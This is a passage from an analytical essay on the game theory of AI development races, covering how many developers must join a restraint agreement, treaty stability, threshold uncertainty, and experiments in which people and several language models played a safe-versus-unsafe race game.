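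The model also assumes that both firms can see exactly where the safety threshold is. In reality, nobody can measure the state of safety work on the same scale as an AI system's capability. Two honest companies could place the threshold differently, and then one company's pacing would look like cheating to the other. A pessimistic company might also race rather than be more cautious. In the model, it would do so if it believed the technology was already well past the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would seem hopeless.

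The speed of safety research is also fixed, so neither firm can pay to raise it. If they could, each would benefit from a faster-rising threshold no matter who paid, so each would have a reason to let the other pay. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan's model of racing developers, safety knowledge grows faster when developers give it a larger share of their computing power. But quadrupling that share makes it grow only one and a half times as fast, so even willing firms might find it expensive to raise g by much.

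Fudenberg and Koh also require the discount rate to exceed the growth rate of profits when both firms race, since otherwise an endless race without disasters would be worth an infinite amount. Companies whose revenue multiplies every year do not meet this condition unless they expect growth to slow, so the model fits a maturing industry better than a booming one.

Finally, no other firm can enter. The hazard depends on whichever firm is furthest ahead, so a third firm that ignored the arrangement could undo it. Suppose an outsider starts 0.3 behind two pacing firms and races. It catches up with them and the safety threshold after 0.6 units of time, then keeps racing. From then on, both pacing firms face the danger it creates whether or not they hold back, so slowing down reduces their profits without making them safer. Their threat to resume racing won't deter an outsider that would race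 anyway. Two firms can hold each other to a slower pace only if every other firm capable of passing them joins or stays far enough behind.

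## How many developers must join before an agreement holds?

An agreement among more than two developers is worth having only if enough of them join to reach Schelling's participation threshold. Each member also needs a reason to stay. Economists have studied what keeps countries in environmental treaties, since no court can force them to remain.

### The smallest group that gains

If the earlier invented example had six equal developers instead of five, a developer that held back would still lose 2.5 points and make everyone, itself included, 1 point safer. If all six raced, each would get 0.

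| Developers holding back | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – |

The threshold is still three, because the extra free rider takes nothing away from the members.

Schelling noticed that a group can also be too large. Suppose three developers commit to holding back whatever the others do. The other three then get 3 each by racing, but would get 3.5 each by forming a second group and holding back too. If four commit instead, the remaining two get 4 each by racing and would get only 3.5 each by holding back, so they have no reason to organize.

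### Why stable groups are often small

An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Kolstad (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, describes the usual test for this. Each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose what is best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

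In the example, a group of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing to hold back, so they would start racing, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider's payoff would fall from 3 to 1.5 if it joined. A group of four is not stable, because if one member left, the other three would continue to hold back and the one that left would get 3 instead of 1.5. Groups of five and six fail for the same reason, so three is the only stable size. Kolstad explains that in this kind of model, the stable group is always the smallest one that gains. Its size is the cost of restraint divided by the benefit to each developer, rounded up, which here is 2.5 rounded up to three.

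The three members and three free riders gain 10.5 points between them, half of the 21 they would gain if all six held back.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such treaties can do little to improve on having no cooperation when many countries share a resource. A treaty may attract many members, but usually only when cooperation brings small gains. The example shows the same pattern if the cost of restraint stays at 2.5 and the benefit changes:

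| Benefit to each developer when one holds back | Gain to each if all six join | Stable group | Total gain from that group | Total gain if all six join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 21 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 2 | 19 | 57 |

When restraint achieves a lot, two of the six developers are willing to hold back by themselves, and the other four don't need to. When restraint achieves very little, the agreement makes sense only if everybody joins, so nobody can leave without ending it. If the benefit of restraint represents protection from dangerous AI, greater danger makes the stable group smaller.

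How small a stable group must be depends on the model's assumptions. Kolstad notes that in one common version of Barrett's model, where each further cut in pollution costs more than the last, the stable group never exceeds three countries. Barrett's later paper, *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), used a many-player prisoner's dilemma and found no fixed limit. On some problems even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation. On others 200 can sustain it, but a treaty among all of the world's roughly 200 countries could enforce itself only if the gains were small.

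Concern for others doesn't necessarily enlarge the group either. When Kolstad added concern for fairness and for everyone's total welfare to a model of pollution agreements, countries cooperated in more situations, but the stable groups became smaller. Some countries outside the groups also cut their pollution voluntarily, so total cuts could still rise.

The full agreement could still hold if each developer considers that its leaving would lead others to leave. The test leaves this out, because it assumes that a developer thinking of leaving expects everyone else to stay. If one developer left a group of six, a second would want to leave the remaining five, and a third would want to leave the remaining four. The first to leave would end up outside a group of three with a payoff of 3, less than the 3.5 it gave up.

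Two separate pacts of three could also keep all six developers holding back, which a single pact of six cannot do. If a developer left its pact of three, its two partners would stop holding back, because continuing would lose each of them 2.5 and gain each only 2. The developer that left would then get 3 from the other pact's restraint, less than the 3.5 it would get by staying. If it left a single pact of six, the other five would keep holding back and it would get 5.

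Repeated dealings can also help. Kolstad cites models in which sufficiently patient countries sustain full cooperation by building punishments into their treaty. The other members must want to carry out these punishments, and such schemes often fail to meet this condition. Barrett concluded in a 1998 paper that the main obstacle to cooperation is deterring free riders, not making members comply with what they have signed.

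### What a winner-take-all race changes

In the example so far, an outsider enjoys the members' restraint but does them no harm. In a winner-take-all race it would also take their customers, or their chance of finishing first. Suppose that each outsider takes t points from each developer that holds back. When m of the six hold back, each of them gets

m − 2.5 − t(6 − m),

and each outsider gets m + tm. The earlier table was for t = 0. A higher t stands for a stronger winner-take-all effect:

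| Developers holding back | Each of them, t = 1 | Each outsider, t = 1 | Each of them, t = 3 | Each outsider, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.5 | 6 | −8.5 | 12 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 8 | −4.5 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 10 | −0.5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – | 3.5 | – |

When t is 1, the participation threshold rises from three to five. A group of five is stable, because if one left, the other four would lose by continuing and everyone's payoff would return to 0. But the one developer outside gets 10, while each of the five members gets 1.5 and each developer in a full agreement would get 3.5. Every developer would therefore prefer to be the outsider, and all six might wait for the others to sign, even though any five would gain by signing.

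When t is 3, an agreement holds only if all six developers join. Five developers holding back would lose 0.5 each, so they would stop as soon as the sixth left. The sixth would then get 0 instead of 3.5, so it has a reason to stay. But when t is 0 or 1, a full agreement loses a member because the other five would keep holding back without it.

A stronger winner-take-all effect therefore makes an agreement harder to start, because more developers must join before anyone gains. But it can make a complete agreement harder to leave, because the others would lose by continuing to hold back while even one rival raced. The temptation to leave is greatest when t is just under 2.5. The remaining five developers still gain slightly by carrying on, and the one that leaves can collect about 17 points. If t is just over 2.5, the five give up and the developer that left gets nothing.

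This protection works only if the other developers find out that one is cheating. At t = 3, a developer racing in secret gets 20 for as long as the rest hold back. Suppose that after discovery everyone races and gets 0. The developer would then gain by cheating if it could hide it for more than about 18% of the time the agreement would otherwise have lasted.

The winner-take-all effect also defeats the plan for two pacts of three members each. At t = 1, if one pact holds back while the other races, each member of the first loses 2.5 and each member of the second gains 6. Each member gains 3.5 if both pacts hold back and 0 if both race, so the two pacts are in a prisoner's dilemma.

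### When nothing happens until enough contribute

Each developer who holds back in the example adds the same amount of safety, however many others do. But sometimes a contribution achieves nothing unless enough people make one. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) models this case, with each person choosing whether to make a fixed contribution to something that benefits everyone.

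In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) set the benefit of success to each person at 1 and the cost of contributing at less than 1. If the group needs three contributors and has exactly three, nobody gains by switching. A contributor who dropped out would lose the benefit, and a fourth person who joined would bear the cost and gain nothing. This outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium even without a treaty. Nobody contributing is also a Nash equilibrium if success takes more than one person. If success takes everybody, the game is an assurance game.

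When fewer than everybody will do, the group still has to settle who contributes. Nöldeke and Peña studied what happens if it cannot, so that each person decides by chance, with the same probability of contributing. In equilibrium, each person's chance of making the difference between success and failure must equal the cost of contributing. With three contributors required and a cost of 0.2, their formulas give these results for the best such equilibrium:

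| People in the group | Chance that each contributes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 97% |
| 6 | 63% | 86% |
| 12 | 30% | 75% |

A larger group has more people who could contribute, but each relies more on the others to do so. Nöldeke and Peña proved that the chance of success always falls as the group grows, as long as the number of contributors required stays the same.

Palfrey and Rosenthal also considered a rule that refunds contributions if too few people make them. They found that the refund raises the expected number of contributors. In the group of six, however, each person's chance of contributing rises only from 63% to 64%, by a similar calculation. The refund protects people from contributing in vain, which seldom happens in this equilibrium anyway, but they can still hope that three others will contribute instead.

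### Requiring a minimum number of members

Many treaties contain a minimum participation clause, under which the agreement binds nobody until a stated number or set of parties has joined. Much like the refund, the clause lets a developer sign without any risk of slowing down while most of its rivals race on. A company that promises to slow down only if its rivals do has the same protection.

In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) asked why countries that know they will be tempted to free-ride would accept a minimum participation clause. They modeled the choice in three stages and worked out the minimum that countries would choose and how many would then sign. In equilibrium, some countries stay out, and the clause keeps the others in the agreement. In a 2003 version of the paper, they point out that this result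 can explain why all countries often agree on such a rule even when some don't intend to sign.

The example of the six developers shows why an outsider would support the clause. Suppose t is 1 and the agreement takes effect only if five join. Each of the five signs because it knows there is no agreement without its signature. The sixth gets 10 instead of 0, so it has good reason to vote for the clause and then stay out.

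Before anyone knows who the outsider will be, all six developers would prefer a clause requiring everyone to join. A full agreement gives each of them 3.5, while under a five-member agreement, a developer equally likely to be in any of the six positions can expect about 2.9. If all six believed the deal would fail if any one of them refused, each would sign, because signing would give them 3.5 and refusing would give them 0.

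But they shouldn't believe it. Suppose five sign and the sixth refuses. The five can let the agreement lapse and get 0, or drop the clause and go ahead for 1.5 each. They will go ahead, perhaps by signing a new agreement without the clause. The sixth can work this out in advance, so it refuses and collects its 10. To make the clause believable, the five would have to make a new deal among themselves impossible, or attach a large penalty to it.

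A clause requiring five developers is credible without any such device, because four would lose by going ahead with the agreement. With t at 3, the same is true of a clause requiring all six. The participation threshold is therefore the largest number a clause can credibly require. In this example, such a clause mainly lets developers sign safely when they aren't sure enough others will follow. It can't by itself bring in a developer the others could do without.

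### A danger with a known edge

The kind of danger a treaty addresses can also make the treaty easier to sustain. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, considered a climate catastrophe that happens if countries' combined emissions cuts fall short of a certain total. If everybody knows the total, and the catastrophe is bad enough compared with the cost of avoiding it, countries no longer want to free-ride and need only coordinate, which a treaty is a good way to do.

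Barrett illustrated this with a six-player game that experimenters had designed for the laboratory. Each player starts with €40. If the players contribute €120 between them, they keep what is left, but if they fall short, each has a 90% chance of losing the rest. Each player therefore keeps €20 if everybody contributes €20, but can expect only €4 if nobody contributes.

Suppose that the six have a treaty and one leaves. The other five can commit to contributing exactly €84 in total, so the one that left must pay the missing €36 or face the 90% risk. It keeps €4 if it pays and can expect €4 on average if it doesn't, so €36 is the most the others can make it pay. The five keep €23.20 each. Unlike a free rider, the player that leaves ends up €16 worse off, while the others end up richer.

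Much depends on who can commit first. If the player that left could convince the other five that it would never pay, their best response would be to contribute €24 each. Each of the five would then keep €16, while the player that left would keep all €40. Barrett assumes that treaty members can bind themselves before outsiders act, because international law requires countries to keep to treaties they have joined.

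Even when countries know the threshold for catastrophe, an agreement to avoid it holds only if the catastrophe would be severe enough. In Barrett's main model, cutting emissions also reduces gradual climate change, so a country that stops cutting still benefits from the others' efforts. In an example with 20 countries, avoiding the catastrophe is worth the cost to the group if the damage to each country is at least 50. But unless that damage is at least 420.5, countries will want to drop out of the effort. Between those two values, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and in this example no treaty can prevent the catastrophe.

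Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference, because countries can act on the average severity, but free riding usually returns when they are unsure where the catastrophe begins. To see why, suppose that each of the six developers would lose 6 points in a disaster, that holding back still loses a developer 2.5, and that outsiders take nothing from participants. If they know that only restraint by all six can prevent the disaster, a developer would save 2.5 points by leaving but lose 6, so it stays, even if the others would never notice its absence.

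Now suppose the number required is equally likely to be anything from one to six. Each developer that holds back then cuts the chance of disaster by one sixth, which is worth 1 point to each of the six. These are the payoffs of the original example, in which the only stable group has three members. Three of the six therefore race, even though the disaster is just as bad as before and each developer gives up just as much by holding back.

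AI developers don't know what level of capability is dangerous or how many of them must hold back to avoid it. These two uncertainties have different effects. If any developer that keeps racing will eventually cross the dangerous level, then all of them must stop short of it, wherever it is. Everyone then knows how many must join, and a full agreement could hold. But the developers would still have to decide how far they may go. If nobody knows where the dangerous level is, each can go a little further for a small extra risk that falls mostly on others, so they are again tempted to free-ride.

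*Racing to Ruin* describes conditions under which the number of firms hardly matters. Its main model has two firms, but it notes that one argument extends to any number. Beyond a certain level of technology, a firm whose rivals have all stopped would rather stop too. The second-to-last firm to stop can therefore count on the last one to follow, the third-to-last can count on both, and so on back to the first. This requires every firm to see immediately when another stops, and all of them to be rational and know that the others are too. The last racer must also prefer to stop, which it doesn't in the six-developer example, because racing alone is worth 5 even when outsiders take nothing, while joining the others is worth 3.5.

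Members can try to create this preference by penalizing outsiders. Barrett's 2013 paper says the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, succeeded partly because its trade restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. In the original example, suppose each member can impose a loss of 0.6 on each outsider without losing anything itself. With three members, an outsider gets 3 − 1.8, or 1.2, but would get 1.5 by joining. A fourth developer therefore joins, which increases the penalty on the other two, and they join as well. When t is 1, the penalty would have to be much larger. Five members would each have to impose a loss of more than 1.3 on the sixth developer for it to gain by joining.

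### Unequal developers

The analysis so far treats developers as interchangeable. Schelling suggested a simple correction for size, which is to count somebody as two people if they affect others twice as much and others affect them twice as much. In the original example, a developer that counts as three would hold back by itself because it is already a group of three, so the participation threshold would be one.

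That works only if large developers have more at stake as well as more influence. In Kolstad's model, a large country can contribute more to the common good but gains no more from each unit of it, so size doesn't affect whether a country joins. An agreement needs the same number of members whatever their size, though a coalition of large countries achieves more than a coalition of small ones.

Developers also differ in how much damage they can do from outside the agreement. If five of the six developers join, each gains 2.5, minus whatever the sixth takes from it. If the sixth is a weak competitor that takes 0.5, the members still gain 2 each and can go ahead without it. If it has the best model and takes 3, they lose 0.5 each. Whether five members are enough therefore depends on which developer is missing, so a minimum participation clause may work better if it names the parties that must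 sign instead of stating a number.

### Newcomers

The number of developers can also grow, and Schelling showed that the threshold sometimes grows with it. If ten ship owners can afford to share the cost of a lighthouse, they can still afford it when more ships arrive. But if enough whalers hunt without limit, the others cannot make themselves better off by agreeing to limit their catch, however many of them agree.

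Schelling's harbor example falls between these extremes. A harbor clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once, and some owners agree to sail only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 can take part and send out 30 ships at a time, which leaves room for the 10 who refuse. With 120 owners, all of them must take part, since a third of 120 is 40.

When outsiders take nothing from members, newcomers to the six-developer industry don't change the threshold of three, as in the lighthouse example. When t is 1, each newcomer that stays outside the agreement lowers every member's gain by 1, as in the whaling example. Five members gain 1.5 each with one outsider and 0.5 each with two. With three outsiders, they would lose 0.5 each, and the agreement would end.

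A complete agreement has the same weakness. When t is 3, a seventh developer that races reduces each of the six members' gains from 3.5 to 0.5. The members would still rather keep the agreement than abandon it, so the newcomer can free-ride and collect 24 points. An eighth developer that races would end the agreement. Restraint also makes entry more attractive, because a newcomer can catch up more easily when the members go slower.

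The number of potential newcomers depends on who is counted. *The Tragedy of Productivity* includes universities, countries and open-source communities along with AI companies, and calls their number large and growing. But it acknowledges that grouping them together doesn't show that they all face the same payoffs. Only those that could reach the frontier while the agreement lasts affect the threshold. Kapelko expects violations to be easier to observe when there are few laboratories, though each deal still takes effort to negotiate and check. If every pair of developers had to verify each other's conduct separately, six developers would need 15 arrangements and ten would need 45.

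Proposals for treaties between states deal with outsiders in two ways. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists countries outside the agreement among the reasons it might fail, and relies on nonproliferation and enforcement against open violations. The agreement would start with confidence-building measures and add restrictions in stages. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead considers how members could leave if an outsider began to catch up. In Finke's scenario, a country that was far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice.

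A right to leave quickly makes joining safer, but it can also weaken the agreement. If members watch the same newcomer and each fears being the last to resume work, one notice of withdrawal could lead the rest to withdraw. In the example where t is 3, a single departure is enough to end the agreement.

### Has anyone estimated the number for AI?

No study has estimated how many AI developers must join for an agreement to hold. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives conditions for a stable agreement between two states or blocs. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, rather than showing that their interests would lead them to sign.

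*To regulate or not* (2019) allows for any number of teams. Some are conditionally safe, meaning they take precautions in the first round and continue only if every team in the group did so in the round before. One reckless team therefore makes all the conditional ones reckless too. Because this rule requires unanimity, the model cannot show whether a smaller group of real developers would gain by holding back without the rest.

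To estimate the threshold, a researcher would need at least three figures: what restraint costs a developer, how much safer each developer's restraint makes the others, and how much an outsider takes from those that hold back. If these are c, b and t, and there are N equal developers, the threshold is the first whole number above

(c + tN) / (b + t).

Companies could perhaps estimate c from their revenue forecasts. The value of b depends on how dangerous AI is and on whether one developer's caution helps much while others race. The value of t depends on how close the market, or the contest between states, is to winner-take-all. Experts disagree about both b and t. With six developers and b at 1, the threshold ranges from two to five developers as c varies from 1.5 to 3.5 and t from 0 to 1.

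## What do people and AI models do when they play these games?

Experiments can show whether people who play for real money behave as the models predict, though the experiments can't supply the missing figures for AI. In some of them, a group tries to reach a target together, and in others, players race each other.

### Reaching a target together

The six-player game that Barrett used to illustrate treaties comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Thirty groups of students played it. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 out of an initial €40 towards the group's target of €120. If the group fell short, players risked losing the money they had left, with a probability that varied.

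| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 50%, paying was worth no more on average than keeping the money, so it isn't surprising that most groups failed. At 90%, success was worth five times as much as doing nothing, but half the groups still narrowly missed the target.

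Those players could not communicate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, let players in a similar game propose a group target and pledge an amount before the first and sixth rounds. The pledges were not binding, yet nine out of ten groups reached a known target of $120. The paper also describes an experiment in which three players in each group had paid nothing in the early rounds and the other three had paid the maximum. Pledges made success much more likely there too, because the richer players could promise to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them.

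### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Pledges stop working when players don't know how much they need to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

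When players know the threshold and each buys 15 chips, a player who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95 but loses €15. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth cuts the risk of missing it by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Adding the €0.05 that each player receives for every chip bought, a €1 chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. The group would do best by buying 200 chips, but no player gains by buying €1 chips, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma.

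When the students knew the threshold, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one member in each gave far less than promised. When the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When they didn't know the threshold, all 20 groups suffered the loss, and 16 of them had bought too few chips to reduce the risk at all.

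The students acted partly against their own self-interest. Theory predicted that those who knew the loss but not the threshold would buy nothing, but their groups bought 77 chips on average, and the most common choice was to buy exactly the ten cheap ones. This did nothing to prevent the catastrophe, because even ten players buying ten chips each would only just reach the bottom of the threshold's range. The students in these groups had pledged about twice as much as they gave.

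How much uncertainty can cooperation survive? Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a sharp dividing line. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of w chips, holding back one expensive chip saves €0.95 and adds a 1/w chance of losing €15. Players should therefore cooperate only if w is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. The results fit the prediction well:

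| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they apparently describe the same groups. In the second row, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it.

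If the same logic applies to AI, a large improvement in knowledge could fail to increase cooperation. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four fifths of the uncertainty, but no group avoided the loss. The range at which cooperation should break down depends on the stakes, however. If the loss had been €30 instead of €15, players should have cooperated with a range of up to about 32 chips. Developers who expected a disaster to hurt them far more than one further step of restraint could tolerate much more uncertainty than these students.

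Information about the threshold may still help when it arrives partway through a game. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, some groups initially knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of them received an unexpected warning that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The wide warning made little difference. After the narrow one, contributions rose significantly, and seven out of ten groups collected at least $120, compared with three out of ten groups that had no warning. With so few groups, that difference in success could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning collected the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, though it would have cost each player just $22.

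### When developers copy whoever is winning

Target games have no prize for coming first. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts added one in *To regulate or not*, which presents an evolutionary model. Instead of working out its best strategy, each developer in the model compares itself with another and is more likely to copy the other's approach if the other earned more. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets out the model's payoffs and extends it to developers with unequal connections.

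In the simplest version, every developer is either always safe or always unsafe. Unsafe developers advance s times as fast, but if they win, they lose everything with probability p. When the prize is close, it matters far more than what they earn along the way. Two safe developers split the prize, and two unsafe ones split it s times as quickly but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both developers are therefore better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% if s is 1.5.

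Safe behavior does not spread on its own at that level, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. In a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, the safe ones earn more only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. When p is between 33% and 78%, developers race even though they would all do better if they were all safe, so regulation can help them. When p is below 33%, forcing them to be safe makes them worse off.

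The effect of a penalty depends on the risk. With Cimpeanu and colleagues' main values and a risk of 50%, two safe developers earn 51 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 38 each, but an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 76. A penalty of 25 removes the gain from racing against a safe rival, and a penalty of 37 makes safety the better choice whatever the rival does. If the risk is only 10%, two unsafe developers earn 69 each. A penalty of 37 would then leave both still racing but earning less, while a penalty of 86 would stop them and leave each with 51. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021), Han, Pereira and colleagues found that punishment could slow unsafe developers or stifle innovation, while rewards for safe ones avoided over-regulation in several scenarios.

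When the prize is far off, the problem can reverse, and developers take fewer risks than would be best for them. They then depend on what they earn each round, and customers leave a developer they catch cutting corners. If customers catch unsafe developers 60% of the time, two unsafe developers still earn more than two safe ones as long as the risk is below 22%. Safety spreads even so, because a safe developer gains the customers that an unsafe rival loses. A regulator who wanted the best result for developers would have to encourage them to take more risks, so regulators need to know how close the prize is as well as how dangerous the race is.

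How developers are connected also matters. Cimpeanu and colleagues got much the same results whether each developer competed with all the others or with four neighbors on a grid. But when the prize was close, unsafe development was less common in networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Making the best-connected developers permanently safe led many others to develop safely too. When the prize was far off, doing this to just one of them, in a network of a thousand developers, was usually enough to make everyone safe, including in cases where more risk-taking would have been better.

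This result probably doesn't apply to the frontier, so it gives little reason to start with the most influential companies there. The benefit nearly disappeared when the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, so it depends on well-connected developers earning more by taking part in more races. The few frontier developers all compete with one another, which is closer to the version in which the network made no difference.

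### People in the race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people on the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. They played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player moved forward one step by choosing the safe option or one and a half by choosing the unsafe one. As in the earlier Deadlock example, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

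Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or half that for a tie. Winners, but not losers, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of their choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

| Maximum risk | Expected points if both are always safe | Expected points if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices after the first round |
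|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, two safe players could expect to earn more than eight times as much as two unsafe ones, yet people chose the unsafe option more than half the time. People were just as likely to choose it when the maximum was 60%, although the researchers had predicted a difference. In a version added later with a maximum of 10%, players chose it significantly more often.

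Suppose a player has to be either always safe or always unsafe, and expects the same of its rival. By the experiment's payoffs, it should be safe at a maximum risk of 60% only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will be safe. At a maximum risk of 90%, this belief threshold falls to 3%. Real players could change course from round to round, which complicates the comparison, but a drop that large should have made them more careful if they were weighing risk and trust as the models assume.

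Their attitude to risk didn't explain their choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, and those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to be unsafe in the race. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. If the rival had just been unsafe, the odds that a player would be unsafe more than doubled. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

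The effect in the paper's title is less certain. After both players had been safe, the one behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one of the two main versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. After a player's own unsafe choice, being behind was instead linked to a lower chance of choosing unsafe again. The evidence that players copied their rival's last move is stronger. However, in the analysis planned in advance, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect of that move was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from reckless people happening to be paired with each other.

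If people do copy their rivals, this could greatly help or hurt an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a threat to race if the other side races can sustain restraint, and many people seem to respond to a rival in roughly that way without planning it. But copying can also turn one unsafe move into a lasting race, especially if a player wrongly thinks a cautious rival is racing.

### AI models in the race

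In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race, each against a copy of itself. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human players. They also calculated how much the rival's last move contributed to a statistical model's predictions of unsafe choices, compared with the score, the risk, the round and the player's own last move.

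| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did, but its choices barely depended on what its rival did. Similar averages can therefore come from very different behavior. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into just three.

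Claude Opus 5 came closest to what a calculating player would do. It was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. It was unsafe 33% of the time overall, which suggests that it was mostly safe at 60% too. That pattern would give two copies the best joint result at every level of risk. Its apparent response to its rival is misleading, because both copies were reacting to the same stated risk. The Gemini models also became more cautious as the risk rose, but even at 90% they were unsafe more than half the time.

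Instructions could outweigh these differences. Changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested. A company that used AI agents to plan its strategy might therefore get a plan to race or a more cautious one, depending on how it described itself.

A sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model understood the game or calculated its payoffs correctly. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed test to an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Qwen was not one of the seven models, so this doesn't show that Claude Opus 5, for example, was confused. The wording may also matter, since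 a model might prefer an option because it is called "safe". In one test that replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the results differed depending on which letter stood for which option.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily as the group grew, as Gan's model of racing developers would suggest. But these results are weak evidence of how the number of competitors affects a race, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk, and adding players also changed the payoffs for each round.

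### What carries over to AI companies?

In these race experiments, the setback hits only the winner. A player who falls behind a reckless rival loses the prize but is out of danger, and with a maximum risk of 90%, staying slightly behind can be safer than winning. A developer whose rival wins the race with dangerous AI is still in danger. Making the setback hit both players would hardly change the experiment, though, because a safe player who loses to an unsafe one has earned only about 5 points and so has little to lose. To reproduce the danger developers face, experimenters would have to give every player savings to lose, as the target games do, and keep the prize for coming first. They would also need to include more than two players and let them make pledges, as an agreement among developers would.

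The players differ from AI companies too. Most of the target games used students, and the race used online recruits, nearly half of them South African, playing for a £2 prize. A board of directors has expert advice, time to think and far more at stake. It might calculate better than the people who raced at a 90% risk, but it also answers to investors who want the company to win.

Companies might cooperate less than the players did, because the players learned the result within the hour, while restraint in AI costs money now and may prevent a disaster years away. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* reports that in a follow-up by Milinski's team, people cooperated less when the reward for reaching the common goal came weeks later, and even less when it went to future generations.

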